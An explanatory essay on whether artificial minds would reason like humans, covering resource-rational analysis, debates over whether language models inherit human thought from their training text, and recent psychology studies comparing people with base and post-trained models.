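Griffiths works out the ideal solution to a problem that a mind faces and then uses it to explain what people do, a method psychologists call rational analysis. Resource-rational analysis also considers the time and effort that thinking takes, so a shortcut that causes occasional mistakes may still be the best method available. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) describes the result as "optimality under constraints", and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) presents the approach as a way to model artificial as well as human cognition.

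On the classical account, a rational agent chooses the action a that has the best expected outcome:

maximise E[u(x) | a]

Here u(x) is the value of an outcome x, and E is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In Griffiths's version, the agent first has to choose a computation c, meaning a way of thinking about the problem:

maximise (the highest E_c[u(x) | a] of any action a) − cost(c)

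E_c is the average according to the estimates the computation produces. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) scores planning strategies in the same way, by their expected rewards minus the expected cost of the computation.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, used this kind of reasoning to ask how long a person should think before choosing between two options. In one of their examples, a driver chooses between a bridge and a tunnel. Suppose that everything she knows makes it 70% likely that the bridge is quicker. If she could take all of it into account, she would always choose the bridge and be right 70% of the time. Instead, she imagines possible states of the traffic one at a time, and the more likely she believes a state to be, the more often she imagines it. Each imagined state is a sample from her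 beliefs, and she takes whichever route was quicker in most of her samples.

Let q be the probability that most of her samples favour the bridge. She is right if she chooses the bridge and it is quicker, or if she chooses the tunnel and that is quicker, so

chance of being right = 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q)

With one sample, q is 0.7 and she is right 58% of the time. With three samples, q rises to 0.784 and she is right 61.4% of the time. With five, q is about 0.837 and she is right 63.5% of the time. Without any thought, she would be right half the time, so the first sample adds eight percentage points and the next two together add less than four.

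Whether the extra samples are worth taking depends on how long they take. Suppose a mind faces a series of such choices, gains a point for each right choice, loses a point for each wrong one, and needs three seconds to act on each. The table compares a slow mind, which takes a second to draw a sample, with a fast mind, which takes a thousandth of a second.

| Samples per decision | Chance of being right | Slow mind: points per hour | Fast mind: points per hour |
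|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 144 | 192 |
| 3 | 61.4% | 136 | 272 |
| 5 | 63.5% | 121 | 323 |
| 101 | 70.0% | 14 | 464 |

The slow mind does best if it stops after one sample. It will then choose the less likely option 30% of the time, and may well give a different answer if asked again. The fast mind does far better with 101 samples, and will choose the more likely option almost every time. Both have the same beliefs and use a sensible method, but the slow mind makes a kind of error that the fast one doesn't.

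A real decision maker wouldn't know in advance that the figure was 70%, so Vul and colleagues averaged over every probability from even odds to certainty. They found that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample, provided that a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. Allowing the agent to stop early when one option was clearly ahead made little difference. If wrong answers carry no penalty and a sample takes as long as an action, it is best to guess without sampling. In 100 seconds, an agent that needs one second to act can make 100 random guesses and expect to get 50 right. If it drew a sample before each action, it would have time for only 50 decisions and would have to get every one right to do as well.

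People seem to decide from very few samples. Vul and colleagues describe an experiment in which Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked people to predict, for example, the total baking time of a cake that had already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the best possible prediction from real baking times. Individual answers varied about as much as the real times did, as they would if each person had thought of one or a few cakes. In another experiment, people who guessed the same quantity twice made independent errors, as if they had drawn a new sample each time.

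These results are evidence that people sample, but not that they do so because thinking takes time and effort. The calculation assumes an amount of time and effort and works out what would follow, and researchers who are free to choose that amount can make many different mistakes look rational. People tend to give too much weight to extreme events because these come to mind easily. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes that this bias might be a rational use of limited time. Someone who draws five samples will almost always miss a one-in-a-thousand disaster, so it could help to think of disasters more often than they happen. But when people learn the odds by trying the options themselves, they tend to give rare outcomes too little weight, and small samples can explain that as well. Unless researchers can independently measure how much time and effort thinking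 takes, it is hard to predict which of these errors a new kind of mind would make.

### The limits that machines have

Griffiths argues that a mind with enough computation would not need subgoals, but some problems can require more computation than any machine has. A Rubik's cube has about 43 quintillion positions, so a table of solutions with one byte for each position would fill 43 million one-terabyte drives. Programs that solve the cube quickly often use the subgoal of first reaching a restricted set of positions from which the rest is easier. Language models have a comparable limit, which they partly get around by writing out a chain of thought. The habit of breaking problems into parts may therefore be common to all minds that face problems too large for them to solve at once, and an AGI would face many such problems.

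Machines also have to limit how many samples they use. A language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities it computes, so a single answer is somewhat like a decision based on one sample. Developers can have the model answer many times and take the most common answer, but they pay for every token. As in the driver's case, somebody has to decide when to stop, here by judging whether more thinking is worth the money.

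The training signal is also limited, because a reward for a correct final answer doesn't show which steps led to it. Training can therefore strengthen a useless step that happened to come before a good answer. People acquire superstitions in much the same way. But a machine's abilities may be uneven in a way that no animal's are, if its developers can reward progress on some tasks much more easily than on others.

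Spending more money can ease many of a machine's limits, but a person can't buy a larger brain. A machine that decides hastily because computation is expensive may decide less hastily once computation is cheap. Similarities between human and machine reasoning that arise because both have limited resources could therefore fade, while those that arise from the structure of the problem, as in arithmetic, would remain.

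Griffiths's account also leaves out what developers find convenient to build with. He thought machines that can copy their memories might not need language, but developers have built their most general systems from language because human text was available in enormous quantities. A language model can make a hurried person's mistakes even when it has plenty of time, because it learned to predict text that hurried people wrote.

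## The view that AI inherits human thought from its training data

If a language model can pick up haste from hurried writers, it may also pick up much else about how people think. An AGI trained on human writing could then reason like us even where neither the structure of the problem nor limited time and memory required it. People often express this by saying that AI is derived from human thought, but the phrase has several meanings, some of which don't concern reasoning.

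The claim that an AI inherits human thought can mean several things. It can mean that people built the system, which is true of any machine. It can mean that the system contains a lot of human knowledge, which is also true of an encyclopedia, though an encyclopedia doesn't draw conclusions. It can mean that developers trained the system to reproduce human inferences, so that, given the evidence a person had, it tends to reach the same conclusion. Or it can mean that people judge the system's work and training adjusts the system to suit them.

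An AI can be judged by people without reproducing their inferences, because a judge who sees only the result, like a program that checks answers, does not constrain how the AI reached it. A chatbot is derived from human thought in all four ways, so people can easily offer evidence for one of them as if it supported another.

### What text prediction rewards

Text prediction is the stage of training most likely to pass on human inferences. Developers measure how badly a network predicts by a number called the loss. It is the average, over all the tokens in a text, of minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next:

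loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the network assigned to a token based on all the tokens before it. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the total, one with probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1000 adds about 10 bits.

A network might be trained to predict the last word of the sentence "Only the cook and the gardener had keys, and the cook was in Leeds that night, so the detective accused the gardener." If it had only identified the two suspects, it might give each a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit. If it also took account of the cook's alibi, it might give the gardener 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. Training reduces the loss, so it favours any internal change that makes the detective's conclusion easier to predict, such as modelling his inference.

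Training encourages this kind of inference only weakly. If a word that depends on it turns up once in a thousand tokens, predicting that word better lowers the average loss by less than a thousandth of a bit, so a network at first gains much more from learning spelling and grammar. The inference also doesn't have to be sound. If the detective always accuses whoever has the best alibi, and the cook has it, the network does better by predicting "cook".

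In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025), the statistician Shalizi points out that this way of fitting a model favours one that matches how often things occur in the text. Suppose that in 70% of stories with a certain beginning the detective accuses the gardener, and in 30% he accuses the cook. A network that gives the gardener a probability of 70% has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A network that gives the gardener 90% has a lower loss when the gardener is accused, but its loss is so much higher when the cook is accused that the average rises to 1.10 bits. Training therefore tends to preserve the whole spread of human conclusions rather than select the correct one.

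The loss depends only on these probabilities, so two networks that assign the same ones get the same loss, even if one weighs the alibi as a reader would and the other does something no reader would recognise.

### Stored thought without a thinker

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), including Shalizi, think that language models contain human thought but do not themselves think. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, they argue that large models, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, let people use information that others have gathered. A market price summarises what many buyers and sellers know, so a baker can respond to a bad harvest abroad without hearing of it. The summary leaves out much of the detail, and nobody can work out from the price who wanted what. They think that a language model summarises text in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for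 help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's replies.

They argue that people and other animals perceive a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals, whereas language models only sample text and have no conception of truth or falsity. Shalizi more bluntly compares the fear of runaway language models to having nightmares about library card catalogues. He takes from the historian Jacques Barzun a distinction between intelligence, which belongs to individuals, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in forms that others can use. The alphabet is one such form, and millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it. Shalizi thinks that language models have learned nearly all our formulas, templates and stereotypes, and that they supply intellect in Barzun's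 sense.

This would explain why a language model's output so often reads like human reasoning. Because training minimises average error, Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations that are common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. People also do worse in unfamiliar situations, but what is familiar to a person depends on their own life, not on how often others have written about it.

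The comparison with a catalogue is less helpful for questions nobody has written about, because a language model can usually answer them sensibly, whereas a catalogue lists only what the library holds. Shalizi attributes this to smoothing, which means that the model treats some contexts that look different as similar, and uses what followed one to predict what follows another. But it can take a good deal of thought to know which contexts are similar. For example, "the cook was in Leeds" and "the butler was in hospital" seem unrelated until one sees that both are alibis. Much of the dispute is about whether this kind of smoothing is a way of reasoning or a substitute for it.

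Even if a model's output is stored human thought, the model may store it in an unfamiliar form. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, describe language models as coarse-grainings of text, or simplified representations that leave out most detail, and add that some of the coarse-grainings inside a network may match no human concept. Farrell and colleagues also see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day have the abilities of an intelligent agent. Their argument is about large models and leaves open how another kind of AGI would reason.

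### Reasoning in the patterns of text

In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) also deny that language models really infer things, and explain in more detail why they seem to. In one of their examples, a laptop is missing and there are footprints by the window. A burglar may have taken it, or a friend may have borrowed it and left through the window. A person might compare the two explanations and choose the burglar because a burglary would also explain a broken lock. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation.

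Floridi and colleagues argue that a model can give the same answer because the people who wrote its training text had already done such reasoning. Text records facts and also forms of argument, such as the way an explanation tends to follow the word "because". A model asked to think step by step writes out steps because written steps often accompany correct solutions in its training text. A model trained only on astrology would give answers that astrologers find plausible. Floridi and colleagues find that the model's reasoning lacks a test. A person can go and look at the lock, but a model with no other equipment proposes an explanation without checking it.

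They are surely right that text contains patterns of reasoning. But their denial that models reason rests mainly on how developers train a network and how it selects tokens, and neither shows what the network computes before it selects one. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the blogger Scott Alexander says that arguments from next-token prediction confuse levels. He writes that a person predicts what she will sense next at the level where an AI predicts the next token, and that at the levels where she is doing something else, the AI is too. His claim about AI needs evidence as much as theirs does, and getting it requires examining what a network does between reading text and producing an answer.

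Two critics of Yudkowsky go further and argue that training on human data should produce a mind similar to ours. Quintin Pope, in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), expects AI systems to occupy only a small part of the space of possible minds, however large that space is. Real data generally occupy a small part of the space of possibilities, just as novels make up a tiny share of all possible strings of letters. Pope also thinks that machine learning systems so far work quite like people, and that learning from human writing makes them more similar still.

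Jacob Cannell, who wrote *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), reaches much the same conclusion from a theory of the brain. He has long held that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine, so what a mind is like depends mainly on what it has learned from. If so, a network trained on the record of human thought should be recognisably human.

The comparison with novels suggests that systems trained on similar data will resemble one another. It gives less reason to expect that they will resemble people, because people don't learn to think from text. A child learns from what she sees and does, and can talk long before she can read. Text is a product of human thought, so a network trained on it has to infer the process from the result. It may arrive at the process people use or at a different one that produces the same text.

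### Predicting a person and being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that we should expect language models to think differently from humans. He imagined an actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes. She makes them when she plays you, but that doesn't mean she is as prone to error as you are. Similarly, a language model learns to predict human errors, which takes different knowledge from making them. A clerk can get a sum wrong just by forgetting to carry the 1, but to play him convincingly, the actress would probably have to know both the right answer and the mistakes he tends to make.

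Predicting text can also be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists the products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer only has to choose 89 and 97 and multiply them to get 8633, but a reader who has to predict what follows 8633 must find its factors. Yudkowsky also mentions news stories whose outcome no human could have foreseen, and rap verses that took someone an hour to compose but that the network has to predict immediately. A man asked to make up some words can say "mongo" without effort, but a mind that gave that word a 20% chance before he said it would have to know a great deal about him. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting text is a different and harder task than being human, so it would be surprising if models trained on it thought as humans do.

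A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, objected that this argument supports a weaker claim than the one in the title. Developers train the model on a prediction task, but that doesn't settle whether the trained model is a predictor, an imitator or something else. The reviewer added that being human has no fixed ceiling either, since a cleverer person does better at most of what people try to do. And to show that models think differently from humans, the reviewer argued, it matters mostly whether the tasks differ, not which is harder. Several of Yudkowsky's critics accepted his point that text prediction keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human ability.

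Text such as lists of large numbers and their factors does not count for much against inheritance, because a network that will never be able to factor large numbers learns little from it. The network can improve mostly on ordinary writing, where the author was following a train of thought, and the easiest way to predict the next step may be to reason the same way. People often predict how a friend will answer a riddle by trying to solve it themselves. But this method works best between people who are already alike, and an untrained network isn't like any person.

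A commenter on Yudkowsky's post preferred an account by a writer known as janus, whose essay *Simulators* describes a model trained on prediction as able to run many different simulations. The same network must be able to continue a sermon, a laboratory report and a quarrel, so it can't just have one author's habits of mind. Yudkowsky rejected the word "simulator", but on either account the human reasoning belongs primarily to the characters in the text, and the network that produces them may work very differently.

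If a language model only imitates human reasoning, nobody can tell from its output alone, because a perfect imitation includes human mistakes. The difference might appear once developers reward something other than imitation. An actress playing a clerk who is bad at arithmetic can drop his errors as soon as she is paid for correct sums, but the clerk can't. Experiments that compare language models before and after post-training can look for a similar change.

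### Makers unlike what they make

AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) outlines another of Yudkowsky's arguments against inferring a mind's nature from its origin, which he develops in that book with Nate Soares. Natural selection favoured people who enjoyed the taste of sugar, because in prehistoric times those who sought out energy-rich food were more likely to survive. Their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains no energy. Nobody could have predicted sucralose, or the peacock's tail, from the rule that traits which help animals survive and reproduce become more common.

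Yudkowsky and Soares discuss what an AI would want, but a similar point applies to how it would reason. Natural selection doesn't plan ahead or consider alternatives, yet it produced animals that do both. Similarly, training by text prediction could produce a mind that does much more than predict text.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticizes the book for relying on parables and analogies. The analogy between natural selection and AI training is also weak on the question of inheritance, because natural selection had no record of anyone's thinking to work from, whereas developers give a network an enormous collection of text in which people reason. To the extent that the analogy holds, it counts equally against concluding that a model can't reason because developers trained it to predict text and concluding that it must reason like us because we wrote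 the text.

### Learning from experience

Later AI systems may inherit less from human thought than language models do. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI will learn mainly from the results of its own actions. David Silver worked on DeepMind's game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, AI systems have nearly exhausted what they can learn from human data, and that the data can't contain theorems or inventions nobody has thought of yet. They expect future agents to keep learning for years, as animals do, rather than start afresh with each conversation.

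Silver and Sutton also want to base rewards on the measured consequences of an agent's actions, which they call grounded rewards. They suggest using heart rates, exam results or the measured strength of a material. If an expert only reads a cake recipe and rates it, the agent can never discover a recipe whose merits the expert fails to see, but it can if somebody bakes the cake and says how it tasted. People would still have some control, because a user could set a goal such as getting fitter, and the system could adjust the mix of signals according to how satisfied the user was.

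Silver and Sutton expect such agents to reason differently as well. They think human language is highly unlikely to be the best medium for thought, and that a system that learns to think from experience could find more efficient ones, perhaps using continuous quantities instead of words. Imitating human thought also means inheriting its errors. An AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People had to test each of these ways of thinking against the world to get beyond it.

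The example can also support the view that AI would reason as humans do. People made those changes by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton want machines to do the same, and say this would mirror human scientific progress in many ways. A machine could discard everything we now believe about physics and still reason much as a physicist does.

### What survives training by reward

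If an AGI is trained mostly by reward, how much it inherits from human thought depends on where that training starts. Training that starts from a model that has learned to predict text can reward only the answers the model tries, and at first those will resemble what people have written. If the model attempts a problem 64 times, an approach it takes one time in five is almost certain to turn up, but one it takes one time in a thousand has only about a 6% chance. When the rare approach does turn up and succeeds, training makes it more likely. Human text gives the search a starting point and a direction, but after many rounds the model may routinely solve problems in a way that hardly anyone has written down.

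Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with a formal proving system. Silver and Sutton say that it learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

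The number of proofs alone doesn't establish that, because many of the 100 million could be variations on what AlphaProof had learned from the first 100,000. People also designed the formal system, so every proof had to meet a human standard. That standard may not be unique to humans, because any mind that needed its conclusions to follow from its premises would need something like it. Such a mind could meet the standard with reasoning that no mathematician would think of.

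There is less evidence about general-purpose models. Silver and Sutton quote the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its model developed advanced ways of solving problems when given only the right incentives, without being taught how. However, that model had already learned from human text, and companies seldom publish how much of their training now uses rewards. It is also unclear how to measure the share that comes from human text. It could make up a very different share of the tokens than of the computing time, and neither figure would measure its influence on the finished model. Text written by other models is even harder to count, because it is new but derives from human writing. Sutton has since cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience, and Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* quotes the founders as calling such synthetic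 data "a big mistake".

Silver now hopes to do without the human starting point. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, he compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a remarkable shortcut, and systems that learn for themselves to a renewable source. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, he left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London and set about raising around a billion dollars for it. Sequoia Capital, the company's lead investor, describes the plan in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* as reinforcement learning with no pre-training and no human data. The British fund Sovereign AI (2026) announced an investment in August, and Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was valued at $5 billion by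 September.

These sums show that investors are confident, but they are not evidence that a general intelligence can be built without human data. The best precedent is AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. But board games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and Silver and Sutton concede that such systems did not progress to open-ended real-world problems.

If Ineffable Intelligence were to build an AGI according to its plan, the machine would derive from human thought only in that people had built it and chosen its rewards. It might still learn a good deal from people. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, but that people are part of that experience. An AGI that worked among people would have to predict their actions and understand what they told it. It could learn much about human reasoning that way, as a language model does,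 but it would have no particular need to reason as they do.

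## What behavioural tests show about how language models reason

If a language model resembles people only because it imitates them, some of the resemblance should fade once post-training rewards something other than imitation. Researchers can check this by giving the same psychology experiments to people, base models and the post-trained versions of those models.

### Before and after post-training

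*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) did this with Psych-201, a dataset of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of experiments. The dataset records each participant's whole session as text, including the instructions, everything they saw and every response. In one experiment, people pressed E if a string of letters was an English word and R if it wasn't. One participant accepted "bloodshed" and rejected "bunkpunk", but also rejected "seaplane". A model that resembles people should predict occasional mistakes like that.

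Binz and colleagues ran the transcripts through models and measured how much probability each model assigned to people's actual responses. They used the same loss as in text prediction, but calculated it only on the participants' responses. They tested base models and their post-trained versions from three families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. In almost every pair, the base model predicted people's responses better than the post-trained version, whether developers had trained that version to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images.

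The gaps are small. Binz and colleagues measure them with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores. Psychologists conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, and the average was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that handle images. But the gap has grown. For instruction-following models in the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Over the same period, the base models became better at predicting people.

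To check whether post-trained models score worse only because they are overconfident, Binz and colleagues also measured how often each model's top answer matched the person's. Overconfidence raises the loss even when a model favours the most common answer, but it would not change this match rate. The rate fell too, so post-training must also change which answers the models favour.

The gap was widest in experiments on reasoning and on language. Binz and colleagues suggest that a base model picks up the rules of thumb people use, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This fits a 2023 report by Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski that human-like errors of intuition had emerged in language models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. The models they tested are now largely outdated.

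Training for correct answers can't be the whole explanation, because training on human preferences can have the same effect. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, point out that people may want an assistant to answer differently from the way they would answer themselves. In its standard mathematical form, preference tuning aims to multiply the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with the reply's reward:

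new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Here β controls how far the model may move from where it started. Suppose 70% of people answer a question briefly and 30% at length, and a model starts with the same proportions. If readers like long answers enough to multiply the weight of those answers by four, the weights become 0.7 for brief answers and 1.2 for long ones, and the model will answer at length 63% of the time. The proportions would stay the same only if every reply earned the same reward.

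Yuan and colleagues also trained models on answers that people had written and voted on in online forums. Models trained with more weight on popular answers were worse at predicting other human answers than models trained on all the answers equally. The same was true of models trained with more weight on unpopular answers or with random weights. Because people had written every answer, machine-written training data can't explain the result.

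Preference tuning could, in principle, make a model match people even if it didn't initially, but only if the reward corrected for exactly the ways the model differs from them. Yuan and colleagues looked for such a correction in three collections of real preferences and found no consistent sign of it.

Post-training can also make models more human-like. Researchers post-trained a model called Centaur on human responses from Psych-101, an earlier and smaller dataset. Binz and colleagues tested it on tasks in Psych-201 that it hadn't seen, and found that its predictions of people had improved by an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10), which is larger than the average losses from ordinary post-training. Giving models details about a person, such as age, nationality and education, hardly changed their predictions of that person's responses (d between −0.02 and 0.02).

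### Judgments that have no right answer

*COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared people with 50 finished models, released between April 2024 and April 2026, on 258 experiments from 100 published papers. Most of the experiments are about common sense. In one trial, a person or model might read about a ball hitting a switch that turns on a machine, then rate from 0 to 100 how far the ball caused this. Other trials are about who deserves the blame for a bad outcome or what a speaker meant. Few of these questions have a right answer, so a model can match people only by judging as they do.

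For each experiment, Wu and colleagues used R², the squared correlation, to compare a model's average responses with people's. An R² of 1 means that the model's averages rise and fall exactly in step with people's, and an R² of 0 means they are unrelated. R² does not depend on the overall level of the judgments, so a model that rated every cause 20 points higher than people do could still score 1.

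The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 0.59 on experiments that used only text, where random answers would score 0.07. Wu and colleagues estimated how high a score could reasonably go by randomly splitting the human participants into two halves and comparing them, which gave 0.93 after a correction for the smaller groups. The best model score was 0.58 for images, against a human figure of 0.95, and 0.43 for video, against 0.92.

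Faulty data don't seem to explain the shortfall. Wu and colleagues recruited 521 new people to repeat 15 of the experiments, and the new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Having read the papers doesn't seem to explain the models' scores either. When shown an experiment's materials, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the paper's exact title in 29 of 175 cases, but it didn't match people significantly better where it recalled the title better.

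Among models with published weights, larger ones matched people better, with a correlation of 0.81 between size and fit on text. Newer models also matched people better, but they tend to be larger, and release date made no significant difference on text once Wu and colleagues controlled for size. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.52 on text and its much later GPT-5.2 scored 0.51, although the score on images rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Over the same two years, models came close to perfect scores on standard tests of mathematics, science and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest that models improved more on these tests because of how they are trained, since a program can check the answer to a sum but can't check a judgment about blame.

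The study by Wu and colleagues also bears on Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting people and being like them, because the models could describe a range of human opinion that their own answers didn't show. People disagree about questions of blame, but when the researchers put the same question to a model repeatedly, as if it were a participant, its answers hardly varied. They therefore also asked each model to estimate how a group of people would answer. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the best estimates on text were 0.10 from the real distribution, compared with 0.05 between two halves of the human sample and 0.28 for a guess that every answer is equally common.

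### Errors that people and models share

Where questions do have right answers, researchers can check whether people and models make the same errors. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short problems about everyday events. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is "colder", because the soup isn't on the stove. People and models both tended to get this wrong, though both did well when the soup was on the stove.

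Studdiford and Lupyan tested whether people answer such questions from an abstract model of the situation or by matching it to familiar patterns. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, it is still north of Ali, so anyone who reasons from an abstract model should find the two problems equally easy. People were right 64% of the time about distant things such as cities and 58% about nearby things such as paintings, and language models also did worse on nearby things. In a follow-up, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew.

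These mistakes were not random, because people in a second group who saw a problem again often repeated their mistake and would even write a justification for it. The original participants were right on 71% of the problems, and the model that matched them best, Google's Gemma 4 12B, was right on 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan used 11 kinds of problem, each worded in two ways, and across these 22 combinations the model's scores correlated closely with people's (0.89).

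Some of the answers counted as errors may be reasonable. Someone who reads that the soup is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may well assume that Ali is about to heat the soup, because otherwise there would be little reason to mention the stove. This assumption is more natural for stew than for coffee. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous. People and models are alike here either way, but the similarity may lie partly in how they fill in an ordinary story, and not only in the mistakes they make.

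Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the source of the likeness inside the models. A transformer contains many attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the relation, such as "north" to "south", and three that changed only the content, such as a painting to a mountain. While the model processed the original problem, they replaced one head's activity with its activity on an altered version and measured how much the model's answer shifted. They called a head content-sensitive if changing the content shifted the answer more than changing the relation did, and abstraction-sensitive if it shifted the answer less.

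They then switched off the most content-sensitive heads in Gemma 4 12B by setting their output to zero, and the model's match with people quickly deteriorated. Switching off the most abstraction-sensitive heads did less damage than switching off heads chosen at random. The results were similar across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that language models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that people's everyday reasoning also relies heavily on pattern matching.

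The experiment is better evidence about the models than about people. Two systems can make the same mistakes for different reasons, and people's mistakes could still come from limits on time and computation like those Griffiths described. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also made the models less accurate, so general damage may explain part of their reduced resemblance to people. Answers alone can't show whether the representations inside models resemble those in brains.

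The strongest models in the study, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, were more accurate than people, answering 87% and 90% of the problems correctly. But their results followed people's less closely than those of Gemma 4 12B did. Some loss of similarity was inevitable, because a model that makes few errors can share few of them with people. The scoring method may also have lowered the measured similarity. Studdiford and Lupyan could measure how strongly most models favoured the right answer, but they queried GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 through an online interface and recorded only whether the answer was right.

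### Explaining away

If a cake comes out flat, the oven may have been too cool or the baking powder too old. Learning that the powder was old gives you less reason to suspect the oven. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people tend to do it only weakly. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked whether language models share this tendency in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*

They describe such cases with a formula in which each cause that is present has its own independent chance of producing the effect:

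P(flat cake) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁)^C₁ × (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ is 1 if the oven was too cool and 0 if it wasn't, and C₂ is defined the same way for old baking powder. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause, when present, will flatten the cake. The background rate b is the chance that something else will flatten it.

Suppose that each cause has a prior probability of 0.5 and a strength of 0.8, and that the background rate is 0.1. The chance of a flat cake is then

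- 0.1 with neither cause,
- 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 with one cause,
- 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964 with both.

If the cake is flat and you know that the powder was fresh, the probability that the oven was too cool is 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.1), or 0.89. If you know instead that the powder was old, it is 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82), or 0.54. The difference of 0.35 measures explaining away. If you know only that the cake is flat, the probability is 0.66, so learning that the powder was old would lower it by only 0.12, while learning that it was fresh would raise it by 0.23.

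In an earlier experiment by Rehder and Waldmann, 48 students answered 11 questions of this kind in stories about weather, the economy and society. Their judgments differed by only about 0.1, whereas the formula gives a difference of 0.35 with the numbers above. Dettki and colleagues put the same questions to more than 20 models, most of which showed much more explaining away than the students did. Most models also avoided the human tendency to think that one cause is more likely when the other is present, even if nothing is known about the effect and the instructions say that the causes are independent.

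It doesn't follow that the models were right about explaining away and the students wrong, because the task fixes no correct value. The instructions give no priors, strengths or background rate, so everyone has to supply their own. Someone who thinks that the stated causes are weak, and that cakes often fail for other reasons, should show little explaining away:

| What you know about the baking powder | Chance that the oven was too cool, if causes are strong (0.8) and the background rate is low (0.1) | The same chance, if causes are weaker (0.5) and the background rate is higher (0.4) |
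|---|---|---|
| It was fresh | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Nothing | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| It was old | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Difference between fresh and old | 0.35 | 0.09 |

A difference of 0.09 is close to what the students showed. Dettki and colleagues also fitted the formula to each set of answers and subtracted the background rate from the average causal strength. The result was lower for the students than for most models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it was close to 1, the value when the causes always produce the effect and nothing else does. In this sense most models were more rule-bound than people. They treated the description as complete, whereas the students seem to have allowed for unmentioned causes.

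The prompts didn't say whether to consider such causes, and Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that this might explain part of the difference. They also studied only one arrangement of causes. The students' habit of linking the two causes is harder to defend, because one independent cause isn't evidence for another, whatever their strengths or the background rate.

The models' judgments still broadly resembled the students'. When the models wrote out a chain of thought before answering, the correlation between their ranking of the cases and the students' rose to as much as 0.85. A model can therefore rank cases much as people do and still lack what psychologists consider typical human biases.

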